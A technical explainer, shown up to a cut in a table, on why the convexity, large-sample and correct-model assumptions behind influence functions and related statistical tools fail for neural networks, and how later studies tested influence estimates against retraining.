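# Convexity, large-sample and correct-model assumptions in theory borrowed for deep learning safety research

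## What convexity, large samples and a correct model guarantee

Safety researchers often want to know which training examples shaped a trained neural network's answer, how far to trust a prediction, which of two models the data better support, and which inputs produced an output. Statistics and game theory already had tools for these questions. Influence functions estimate how a fitted model changes when one training example gets slightly more or less weight. The Laplace approximation replaces the full distribution of plausible parameters with a Gaussian, a bell curve with one dimension per parameter. Bayesian model selection ranks families of models by the probability they assign to the data. Shapley values divide a total among the players who produced it.

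The Shapley value rests on axioms about cooperative games. The other three tools come from statistics, and their proofs assume some combination of a convex loss, plentiful data and a correct model. Neural networks meet none of these assumptions. A method can still work where its proof does not apply, but then the reason to trust it has to come from experiments. How much goes wrong depends on which step of the proof needed which assumption.

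### Convexity

Training a model means searching for parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that make a loss small. The loss measures how badly the model fits the training data, and one can picture it as a landscape over the space of parameters. A convex loss has no separate valleys: a straight line between two points on the surface never passes below the surface. If the loss is strictly convex, the line runs above the surface everywhere between its ends, and then there is at most one minimum. Take any two candidates, the second at least as high as the first. Walking from the second towards the first, one would go downhill at once, so the second was no minimum. (There may be none at all: eˣ is strictly convex and slopes down for ever.)

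A proof about changing the data also needs the minimum to move smoothly as the data change. This depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. If the Hessian at the minimum is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, adding a small linear term to the loss moves the minimum by roughly the term's slope divided by the curvature. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee this, because a strictly convex function such as x⁴ can have a second derivative of zero at its minimum. Adding −0.004x moves the minimum of x⁴ from 0 to 0.1 but moves the minimum of x² only to 0.002, and the ratio between the two shifts grows without limit as the added slope approaches zero. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought influence functions to neural networks, assumes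 both strict convexity and a positive definite Hessian and writes them as one condition.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that earlier derivations used strict convexity to make the new minimum a well-defined function of the change in the data, and then to differentiate that function. They prove that an invertible Hessian is enough for both steps locally. If the gradient is zero at the starting point and the loss changes slightly, there is exactly one zero-gradient point nearby, and it moves smoothly as the loss changes. Convexity adds the global guarantee that retraining from scratch would end at that point.

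### Large samples

Statisticians usually derive their loss from a likelihood, the probability that the model gives the observed data, read as a function of the parameters. Squared error, for instance, is the negative logarithm of a likelihood with Gaussian noise, up to constants. Geyer (2003) derives the central result for a single parameter in *5601 Notes*, a set of university lecture notes. At the estimate, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Expanding that slope to first order around the true parameter value shows that the error of the estimate is approximately the slope at the true value divided by the negative of the curvature there. Both the slope and the curvature are sums over the n training examples. By the central limit theorem, the slope is nearly Gaussian, with a typical size that grows like √n. By the law of large numbers, the curvature is approximately n times a constant.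 The error is therefore nearly Gaussian with a spread proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the spread.

The constant is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between nearby parameter values. With several parameters, it becomes a matrix, and instead of dividing by it we multiply by its inverse.

The matching result in Bayesian statistics is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which describes the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after seeing the data. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reviews the classical form, in which the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by n. The influence of the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, fades.

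These results are asymptotic, meaning they hold in the limit of unlimited data. Geyer notes that the approximation becomes good at some sample size n, which may be far larger than the n at hand. He writes that "theory is no help" in finding out whether the present n is large enough, so one has to simulate. The standard statements also keep the number of parameters fixed while the data grow. *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) extends them to a growing number of parameters and gives explicit error bounds at finite sample sizes, but the covariance of its Gaussian still comes from the inverse of an information matrix.

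### A correct model

A model family is well-specified, or realizable, if some setting of its parameters exactly reproduces the process that generated the data. Otherwise it is misspecified. The derivation above assumes a well-specified family in two places, first to supply the "true value" around which one expands, and then to treat the Fisher information as a single quantity. One can compute it as the variance of the slope that one example contributes (V) or as the average curvature per example with its sign reversed (J), and the assumption makes the two equal. Geyer shows this by differentiating the identity that the model's probabilities add up to one, a step that works only if the data come from the same parameter value at which one takes the derivatives.

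White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, built on earlier work by Berk and Huber to establish what still holds when the model is wrong. The estimate still converges, and it is still nearly Gaussian with a spread proportional to 1/√n. But its limit is now the "pseudo-true" parameter, the member of the family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Because V and J are no longer equal, the covariance is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich, and the usual significance tests become invalid. White also used the theory to derive tests that detect misspecification.

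Suppose an analyst models measurements as Gaussian with unknown mean and variance 1, but the true variance is 4. The estimated mean still converges to the true mean. J is 1 and V is 4, so with 100 measurements the true standard error is 0.2. A Bayesian posterior with a flat prior depends on J alone and has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. If the true variance were ¼, the same interval would be twice as wide as it should be. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds, in a much more general setting, that posteriors from wrong models can be overconfident or overcautious, depending on the true distribution.

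The sandwich estimator corrects only the error bars. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses that the pseudo-true parameter may still not be the quantity the analyst wanted to know.

### Regular and singular models

All of these results divide by a curvature or an information matrix, but in some models the curvature or information is zero in certain directions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) follows the statistician Sumio Watanabe's definitions. A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probability distributions. It is regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise.

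Identifiability and positive Fisher information can each fail without the other. In the model y = a²x, the values a and −a make identical predictions, so the model is not identifiable, but its Fisher information is positive everywhere except at a = 0. In y = a³x, every value of a gives a different line, so the model is identifiable, but its Fisher information is zero at a = 0.

Non-convexity and singularity are also separate properties. If the best slope is 1, the squared loss of y = a²x has minima at a = 1 and a = −1 with a hump between them, so it is not convex. But the curvature at each minimum is positive, and the theorem of Schioppa and colleagues applies near either one. The loss of y = (a + b)x is convex, but its minima form the line a + b = 1, and its Hessian is singular at every point. One can handle separate minima by picking one and working near it, but this does not help with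 a line of minima, because the flat direction remains in any neighbourhood, however small.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, show that a small change can move a model from one class to the other. Logistic regression with one input passes α + βx through an S-shaped curve, and its Fisher matrix is invertible under mild conditions. Multiplying the output by a new parameter δ and adding another parameter γ gives a neural network with one hidden unit. In this network, α = β = γ = 0, δ = 1 produces the constant ½, and so does γ = ½, δ = 0 with any α and β. At β = 0 the derivatives with respect to γ and δ are both constants, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. Their main theorems suggest that this property also has a benefit. For regular models of the kind they consider, there is always some real relationship in data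 for which the best fit is a constant, whereas the best-fitting network always captures part of any relationship.

### The two-weight model

The smallest model with both troubles at once is y = abx, a network with one input, one output, two weights and no non-linearity. Take as loss half the mean squared error over the training data. Write S for the mean of x², and c for the slope that least squares would choose, the mean of xy divided by S. Expanding the square gives

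L(a, b) = ½S(ab − c)² + constant.

The model depends on the weights only through their product, so every pair with ab = c fits equally well. If c = 2, then (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) give the same model. When c is not zero, these pairs form a hyperbola with two branches, one for each choice of signs. The loss is not convex, even between two points on the same branch. The point halfway between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), whose product is 2.25, so the loss is higher there than at either end.

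The Hessian has Sb² and Sa² on the diagonal and S(2ab − c) off it. On the valley floor, where ab = c, the off-diagonal entries reduce to Sab. The matrix is then S times the vector (b, a) multiplied by its own transpose, so it has only one direction of curvature. The eigenvalue is S(a² + b²) along (b, a), which points up the valley walls, and zero along (a, −b), which points down the length of the valley. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, derive the same structure for a chain of any number of weights. Their loss omits the factor ½, so their eigenvalue is twice as large.

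The non-zero eigenvalue also varies between weight settings that give the same fitted function. With S = 1 and c = 2, it is 5 at (1, 2), 16.25 at (4, ½) and about 400 at (0.1, 20). It is smallest, at 2S|c|, when the two weights have the same magnitude.

More data do not help. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the Fisher matrix at any (a, b) is the average of x² times the same product of vectors, so it has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter value and every sample size. The data do determine the product ab. Rewritten with one parameter w = ab, the model is ordinary regression through the origin, which is strictly convex and regular. If one example is given more weight, c shifts to a new value that can be calculated exactly, but the changes in a and b are not uniquely determined. Training moves the weights to a point on a new hyperbola, and which point depends on where they started.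 Moon (2026) explains why in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, which analyzes gradient descent on this loss with S = 1. Near the valley floor, one step of size η multiplies a small displacement across the valley by 1 − η(a² + b²) and a displacement along it by exactly 1, so gradient descent does not return the weights to any particular point on the floor.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, also has this product structure, because it learns an update to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) analyses a simplified problem in which the minimisers are all the pairs of matrices whose product equals one fixed matrix.

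### Where neural networks fall short

In a full-sized network, the assumptions fail for several reasons, with different consequences. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, does not change the function the network computes. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Each reordering of a minimum is another minimum, so the loss cannot be strictly convex. These minima are generally separate points, like a = 1 and a = −1 above, and do not by themselves make the Hessian singular.

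Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a unit can be rescaled: multiplying the weights and bias going into it by any positive number k, and dividing the weights coming out by k, leaves the network's function unchanged. Because k can vary continuously, these equivalent settings form a valley, as in the two-weight model. Murfet and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that the derivatives of the network's output are linearly related, so the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every non-trivial setting of the weights. If the model is correct, the Hessian of the expected loss is also degenerate at any weights that match the truth. They add that rescaling is only one source of the degeneracy.

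Suppose a network with d weights and a single output fits n training examples exactly under squared loss. Because every error is zero, the Hessian is a sum of n matrices, one per example, each with curvature in a single direction. If d is larger than n, at least d − n eigenvalues must be zero. Large-sample theory covers the opposite case, where d is fixed and n grows. Depth creates flat directions even with ample data. For linear networks of m layers whose input and output have equal size, Mulayoff and Michaeli show that the valley takes up at least a fraction 1 − 1/m of the dimensions, which is 90% for ten layers.

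Training also tends to stop before it reaches a minimum, at a point where the gradient is not zero and the curvature can be negative. In the two-weight model, the Hessian at a = b = 0 has eigenvalues S|c| and −S|c|, so a run that stops near the origin is near a saddle point. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network for 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was still not positive definite. Another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Schioppa and colleagues measured a smallest Hessian eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet, a standard image classifier.

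Correct specification is harder to check, since nobody can write down the process that produces photographs or text. In *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, Mattei (2019) considers it overoptimistic in most applied work to suppose that the true process is among the models under test. This applies to simple models as much as to networks. Correct specification is also the only one of the three assumptions that classical statisticians had already learned to do without, and White calculated what is lost without it.

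### Stating an assumption and dropping it

Using a theorem when its conditions don't hold is legitimate if the user says so and measures the result. Koh and Liang set a good example. They state that they assume strict convexity before giving the first formula, and they mark where the derivation uses it. They then spend a section applying the formula to a network that violates this assumption and comparing the predictions with actual retraining. Readers can tell what claim the evidence supports, even if they disagree about how far it generalizes.

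Other authors acknowledge the problem but proceed anyway. Murfet and colleagues note that two papers from 2017 and 2018 used the Laplace approximation to explain why networks generalise to new data, although both acknowledged that it was inappropriate for networks. Neither acknowledgement indicates how large the error is. Mattei calls his own treatment of the conditions behind the Laplace approximation "laconic", but he names the two that fail most often in practice: that the estimate lies in the interior of the parameter space, and that the Fisher matrix is invertible.

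An unstated assumption is worse, because readers learn of it only when the method fails and someone looks for the cause. Schioppa and colleagues looked for the cause in influence methods after other researchers had found that the estimates were poor predictions of what retraining would do. They describe several of the assumptions they list as "either implicit or not investigated in prior work". One was in TracIn, which adds up an example's effects over the steps of training. Adding them up this way assumes that each step is independent of the ones before it, although an early change to the weights alters every later step.

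## Influence functions: from convex models to neural networks

The influence function began in robust statistics, the study of estimators that a few bad measurements cannot badly distort. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats an estimator as a function that takes a distribution of data and returns a number, and studies its first derivative. This derivative, the influence function, measures how fast the number changes as one mixes in a little extra data at a point x. It is bounded for the median, but for the mean it is x minus the mean, so a single measurement can move the mean by any amount.

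Hampel wanted to know which estimators are robust, while regression analysts took the estimator as given and asked which data points it depended on. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of how much each point contributes to a least squares fit. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended this to groups of points. Both papers deal with full rank linear regression, where no input variable is a linear combination of the others. That condition makes the squared loss strictly convex and its Hessian invertible, and an analyst can check it before fitting the model.

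Cook (1986) thought the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" to an analyst who reweights cases in one data set. Hampel's construction needs a suitable function of the true underlying distribution, which such an analyst may have no use for. This objection is unrelated to convexity. The version that machine learning inherited uses only the data set.

### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang took the formula from *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) and derive it in an appendix, warning that the derivation is "not fully rigorous". Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, θ* the parameters that minimise it, and L(z, θ) the loss on one example z. Let θ(ε) be the minimiser of R(θ) + εL(z, θ), which gives z a small extra weight ε. The aim is to find the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0.

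The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The notation θ(ε) assumes a unique minimum for each small ε. If there are several, the notation is ambiguous, and in a flat valley there is no natural choice among them. The derivation also requires θ(ε) to approach θ* as ε shrinks. Strict convexity guarantees uniqueness over the whole parameter space. The local theorem of Schioppa and colleagues guarantees both uniqueness and convergence near θ*, provided the Hessian is invertible.

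Now write Δ for θ(ε) − θ* and H for the Hessian of R at θ*. Expanding to first order gives

∇R(θ*) + ε∇L(z, θ*) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ*)]Δ ≈ 0.

The first term vanishes because θ* is a minimum. If training stopped early the term is still there, and it adds a shift to Δ that has little to do with z. To solve for Δ one has to invert the matrix in brackets, which for small ε means inverting H. Keeping only the terms proportional to ε leaves

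dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

Upweighting a training example z changes the fitted parameters θ* at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), where H is the Hessian of the training loss. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes at the rate −∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), which is the number most users report.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the loss having a single minimum and the training algorithm finding it. Even with a convex loss, a training run that stops too soon may not reach the minimum.

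Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the parameters is H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)/n. The derivation needs a large sample here because a linear approximation has to hold from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n. For regression through the origin, y = wx, the estimated change in w is exactly 1 − h times the true change, where h is the example's share of the sum of squared inputs. With 100 inputs of equal size, the estimate is 1% too small, but for an outlying input that supplies half of the sum, it is half the true change. The whole error comes from the term ε∇²L(z, θ*), which the last step of the derivation dropped.

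The derivation of influence functions does not assume that the model is correct. θ* is the parameter vector that best fits the data at hand, whether or not the model family contains the process that produced them. Influence functions therefore depend on convexity (or a local substitute for it) and on sample size, but misspecification does not directly undermine them.

### Influence in the two-weight model

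Take the model y = abx from the previous section, trained until ab = c. Let g be the slope of the example's loss with respect to the product ab. The example's gradient in the two weights is then g times the vector (b, a), and the equation for the response becomes

S(b·da/dε + a·db/dε) = −g.

That is one equation in two unknowns. Adding any multiple of (a, −b), the direction along the valley, to a solution gives another solution, so the response of the individual weights is undefined. But the bracket on the left is the rate at which the product ab changes, so the predicted slope has a definite response, −g/S, which agrees with ordinary regression on w = ab.

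A computer program that tries to invert H will still fail, since H has a zero eigenvalue. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to H. It raises every eigenvalue by λ. The vector (b, a) is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue S(a² + b²), so the damped estimate of the slope's response is the true response multiplied by

S(a² + b²) / (S(a² + b²) + λ).

With S = 1 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.667 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.990 at (10, 0.1), even though both pairs of weights give the same line, y = x. Two people who trained the same function and applied the same formula would disagree by almost a third about how much an example mattered, only because their training runs ended at different weights.

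With λ = 0.01 the factors are 0.995 and 0.9999, so the disagreement hardly matters. How much damping distorts an estimate depends on the size of λ relative to the curvature in the directions that affect predictions. Here only one direction affects them, and its curvature is never below 2. In a network whose curvatures vary widely, a value of λ that is harmless in one direction can be much larger than the curvature in another.

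Stopping early is worse. Suppose S = c = 1 and the run stops at a = b with ab = 0.3, well short of the floor. The Hessian now has eigenvalue −0.1 along (b, a). The correct multiplier for the example's slope g is −1, but the undamped formula gives +6, which is wrong in both size and sign. Damping of 0.01 leaves the eigenvalue negative and makes the multiplier 6.7. Damping of 0.11 makes the matrix barely positive definite, and the multiplier becomes −60. Damping of λ = 0.7 gives the correct −1, but one would have to know the answer already to choose that value. A positive definite matrix therefore guarantees that the formula returns a result, but not that the result is a good estimate.

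### The step to neural networks

Koh and Liang wanted to explain a prediction by tracing it back to the training data. Their main technical contribution was to make influence functions faster to compute. Inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations, so they never form the matrix. They compute only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

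Both of their procedures again rely on H being positive definite. Conjugate gradients computes H⁻¹v by finding the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, but no minimum exists if H has a negative eigenvalue. The other procedure, a stochastic method for large data sets, adds up the series I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, with the loss scaled so that no eigenvalue of H exceeds 1. For a positive eigenvalue μ, the sum converges to 1/μ. If μ is zero, the sum grows by one at every step, and if μ is negative, it grows exponentially. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps still returns a finite answer, and the output may not show that anything went wrong.

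Koh and Liang were open about dropping convexity. They state the assumption at the outset, mention models "where the theory breaks down" in their abstract, and present damping as a repair for Hessians with negative eigenvalues. They interpret damping as replacing the loss with a convex quadratic approximation around the trained weights, which in effect adds a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from those weights. They also address networks that have not quite converged. They argue that a single Newton step, the jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation, splits into a part that is the same for every training example and a part proportional to the influence estimate. Close to a minimum, the leftover gradient therefore need not distort comparisons between examples.

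The evidence for the non-convex case is a single experiment. Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the network small because they had to retrain it so many times. For one misclassified test image, they estimated influence with damping of 0.01 and took the 100 training examples with the largest estimates. They removed each example in turn, each time training for another 30,000 steps from the existing weights. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. They add that the trend held more broadly for other test points.

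Almost everything else in the paper concerns convex problems. The hospital readmission and spam examples use logistic regression. The image experiments use Inception, a large network for its time, but freeze every layer except the last. Koh and Liang point out that this amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. In that setting, they altered a single training image imperceptibly, retrained the last layer and flipped the network's prediction on 335 of 591 test images. The attack is impressive and has obvious security implications, but it is evidence about influence functions in a convex setting, where the theorem applies.

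They are more confident in their introduction, where they write that the estimates "remain accurate" as differentiability and convexity degrade. That was a fair summary for a 2,616-parameter network. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues note, researchers have since applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, about 20 million times as many.

### How later users handled the caveat

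Many later papers repeat the assumption. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states strict convexity in its preliminaries, then adds damping for the case where it fails. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) builds its theory first for convex models and lists a positive definite Hessian as a condition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states that an overparameterised network's Hessian has zero and near-zero eigenvalues, and measures influence under several damping constants. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making a trained model forget chosen data, describes the behaviour of influence functions in deep learning as poorly understood and uses an approximation at the level of the final classifier to avoid inverting the full Hessian.

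*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) notes that network Hessians are often indefinite, yet it formally assumes strong convexity and states that damping, with λ = 0.01, ensures positive definiteness. Damping of 0.01 does so only if every eigenvalue is above −0.01, and Schioppa and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, measured one of about −5 in an image classifier. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, recommends a safer substitute, the Gauss-Newton Hessian. This matrix leaves out the network's own second derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the network's outputs, so any positive damping makes it invertible. However, the result is the response of a different, better-behaved loss.

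Some safety applications emphasize other issues. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) looks for the training examples behind a language model's unsafe outputs. Its overview of attribution methods cites Koh and Liang and identifies the amount of computation required as the obstacle. *IF-CPS* (2026), which deals with software that controls physical machines, replaces the test loss in the formula with a smoothed measure of safety violations to trace violations to particular training demonstrations. This changes one of the two gradients but keeps the inverse Hessian and all its requirements.

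*Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to label, sets the best example among these recent users. It lists each way its setting departs from the assumptions of its own proposition: training does not reach an exact minimum, the Hessian need not be positive definite, and the calculation covers only the last layer. It adds damping of 0.01 and then compares the scores with the retraining results they are meant to approximate. Most of the others add damping and check no further. On the whole, researchers in the field have been open about the assumption but have paid much less attention to the size of the error.

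### Checking the estimates against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the first large test in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They treated Koh and Liang's small network as one success and asked which other networks would give the same result. They mainly used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A score of 1 means that the estimates put the training examples in the same order as retraining did, and 0 means no relation.

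They began with a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers. The network is small enough to compute the exact Hessian, which rules out errors from approximate inversion methods. When they trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508.

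The two-weight model suggests a reason. Adding weight decay of ½κ(a² + b²) to its loss, with S = c = 1 and κ = 0.01, removes the valley and leaves two separate minima, at a = b ≈ ±0.995. The curvature along the former valley is now 2κ, or 0.02. Because this is positive, the Hessian is invertible, and the formula gives the correct response of the slope without damping. Unlike damping, which enters only the formula, weight decay is part of the training loss, so it also acts during retraining. Basu and colleagues themselves attribute the fall to a larger error in the first-order approximation. Without weight decay, the parameter changes they predicted with the formula were much further from the ones they measured.

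Widening the Iris network's hidden layer from 8 units to 50 also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks did worse than shallow ones. The table gives Spearman correlations for larger image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each correlation is for the test image with the highest loss. The networks run roughly from the smallest and shallowest to the deepest.

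| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The top row is close to a replication of Koh and Liang's check, which succeeds with a Pearson correlation of 0.95. So the 2017 result was sound, but it didn't carry over to bigger networks. The decline from 0.87 to 0.22 on MNIST with weight decay is hard to dismiss.

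Finer comparisons are less reliable because each entry rests on one test image and 40 training examples. With 40 pairs, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.3 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap between VGG14 and ResNet-50 on MNIST is not meaningful. Weight decay also doesn't always help, since three of the five networks tested on CIFAR-10 scored higher without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that the right amount of weight decay may differ between architectures.

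The choice of examples also mattered. In a separate experiment with the small network, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, even with weight decay. The good scores applied only to the training examples with the largest estimated influence, and agreement was much poorer for those at the 30th percentile. Koh and Liang had checked only the top 100, which is reasonable for producing a short list of examples to inspect but gives little evidence about the other several thousand.

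On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, Basu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with two test images and the 50 highest-scoring training examples for each. The correlations between the estimates and the results of retraining were all below 0.15. They doubted that retraining was a reliable check here, because training the original network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. Removing one photograph would probably change the loss far less. The low correlations may therefore reflect noise in the retraining as much as error in the estimates, and the two can't be separated in this experiment.

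### What counts as the true effect

All of these tests measured the "true" effect of an example by continuing to train from the network's existing weights, as Koh and Liang had done. Literal leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch. In the two-weight model, the difference affects only the weights, because every point on the new valley floor gives the same slope. A full network has many separate minima that can compute different functions, so the starting point can also change the predictions.

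Starting retraining from the trained weights should favour the influence estimate, since the formula also assumes that the model stays near those weights. Basu and colleagues defend this shortcut on practical grounds, and found that it differed little from retraining from scratch in the resulting parameters and gave similar correlations. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch with random initial weights and random batches gives a different model even when the data are identical, so it would take many runs to separate the effect of an example from chance.

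Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure was responsible for the reported fragility. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times with different random starts and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attributed the disagreement to a lack of statistical rigour in the work of Basu and colleagues, who had reported no significance tests. The criticism is fair, because a trend across a handful of single runs is weak evidence when results vary between runs.

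But the repetition differed from the original experiment in that Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer of each network and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. With the earlier layers frozen, the usual classification loss is convex in the remaining weights. The test was therefore a convex problem for their ordinary networks at any depth, so it isn't surprising that depth made little difference. The finding is consistent with Koh and Liang's success on a frozen Inception network, but it leaves open whether depth makes influence estimates less accurate when all the layers are trained.

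They also object to the Spearman correlation, and show two cases that both score about 0.85, although the estimates match the measured changes in one and are far off in the other. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't explain the low scores that Basu and colleagues reported.

Their objection to the retraining shortcut is stronger. They plotted the test loss during retraining, and it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST. They read the jumps as a sign that the model had left its original minimum, in which case the measured change is not the local response that the formula estimates. In ten repetitions on MNIST, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters grew, in line with the 2020 results. Epifano and colleagues admit that they could not establish where or why the validation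 fails. They conclude that there is no good evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, but by the same reasoning there was no good evidence that they were accurate in large networks either.

This exchange is now mostly of historical interest, because both sides assumed that influence estimates should predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) summarises the later view that, in neural networks, the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and that much of the apparent error comes from where retraining starts and from networks that had not converged. Researchers are still testing the method, and *Under the Influence*, a controlled evaluation, appeared in November 2026.

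## What influence estimates measure when the loss is not convex

With enough damping, the influence formula gives a number for every training example of any network. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accepted that this number often predicts the effect of leave-one-out retraining poorly, and worked out what it does approximate. They started from retraining, changed one thing at a time until they reached the formula, and measured how far the network's predictions moved at each change.

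### From retraining to the formula

The first change is where retraining starts. Bae and colleagues call retraining from the original random weights a cold start and retraining from the trained weights a warm start. The warm-start gap is the difference in predictions between the two, and it is zero when the loss is strictly convex.

Damping penalizes moving away from the trained weights, so a damped estimate describes a warm start with that penalty added. The proximity gap is the difference the penalty makes to the result.

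If the original run stopped short of a minimum, and one then deletes an example and trains for longer, much of the change in the weights comes from the extra training rather than the deletion. Bae and colleagues remove this effect by replacing the training loss with one that the current weights already minimise, and the difference this makes is the non-convergence gap. To the extent that this gap explains why influence estimates disagree with retraining, they consider the estimates more useful, because a person asking about one example does not want to know what longer training would do.

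The two remaining approximations cause errors in the ordinary sense. Linearization error comes from replacing a curved response to ε with a straight line, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only roughly. The gaps are not errors in this sense, because each is the difference between correct answers to different questions.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped, f(θ, x) the network's prediction for input x, and ε a small extra weight on example z. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the change from θˢ to the weights θ that minimise

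(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The D in the first term is a Bregman divergence. It takes the loss ℓ at a new prediction y and subtracts the tangent to the loss at the old prediction yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y, t) − ℓ(yˢ, t) − ∇ℓ(yˢ, t)·(y − yˢ).

For squared error, ℓ = ½(y − t)², the label t cancels and D is ½(y − yˢ)². So this term penalises any change in the predictions on the training data, even where the original predictions were wrong, which amounts to training the network on its own original outputs. The term εL(z, θ) changes the weight on z, with ε = −1/n for removal, and the last term is the damping penalty.

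This objective does not need a loss that is convex in the weights. If ℓ is convex in the predictions, as squared error and cross-entropy are, D is never negative, and it is zero when the predictions stay the same. With λ above zero, θˢ is then the single lowest point at ε = 0, however early training stopped. The second derivative at that point is also simple. The network's own second derivatives enter only after multiplication by the slope of D, which is zero there. What is left is the Gauss-Newton Hessian G plus λ times the identity matrix, so the response to first order is

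−(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ) per unit of ε.

The earlier run of the two-weight model y = abx, with S = c = 1, stopped at a = b with ab = 0.3. The correct multiplier for the example's slope g was −1, but the full Hessian with damping of 0.01 gave 6.7. G has an eigenvalue of 0.6 in the relevant direction, so with the same damping the new formula gives −0.6/0.61, or about −0.98.

Two networks that compute the same function can still have different PBRFs, and each PBRF depends on the λ that the user chose. In the earlier two-weight model with λ = 1, the formula gave multipliers of −0.667 at weights (1, 1) and −0.990 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs give the same line. Both numbers are correct to first order as estimates of the PBRF, because its definition includes the penalty on moving the weights.

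### How well the estimates match

Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They compared the influence formula's predicted change in test loss with the change they measured under each definition. The table gives Pearson correlations first, then Spearman rank correlations.

| Network | Cold start (Pearson) | Warm start (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | Cold start (Spearman) | Warm start (Spearman) | PBRF (Spearman) |
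|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
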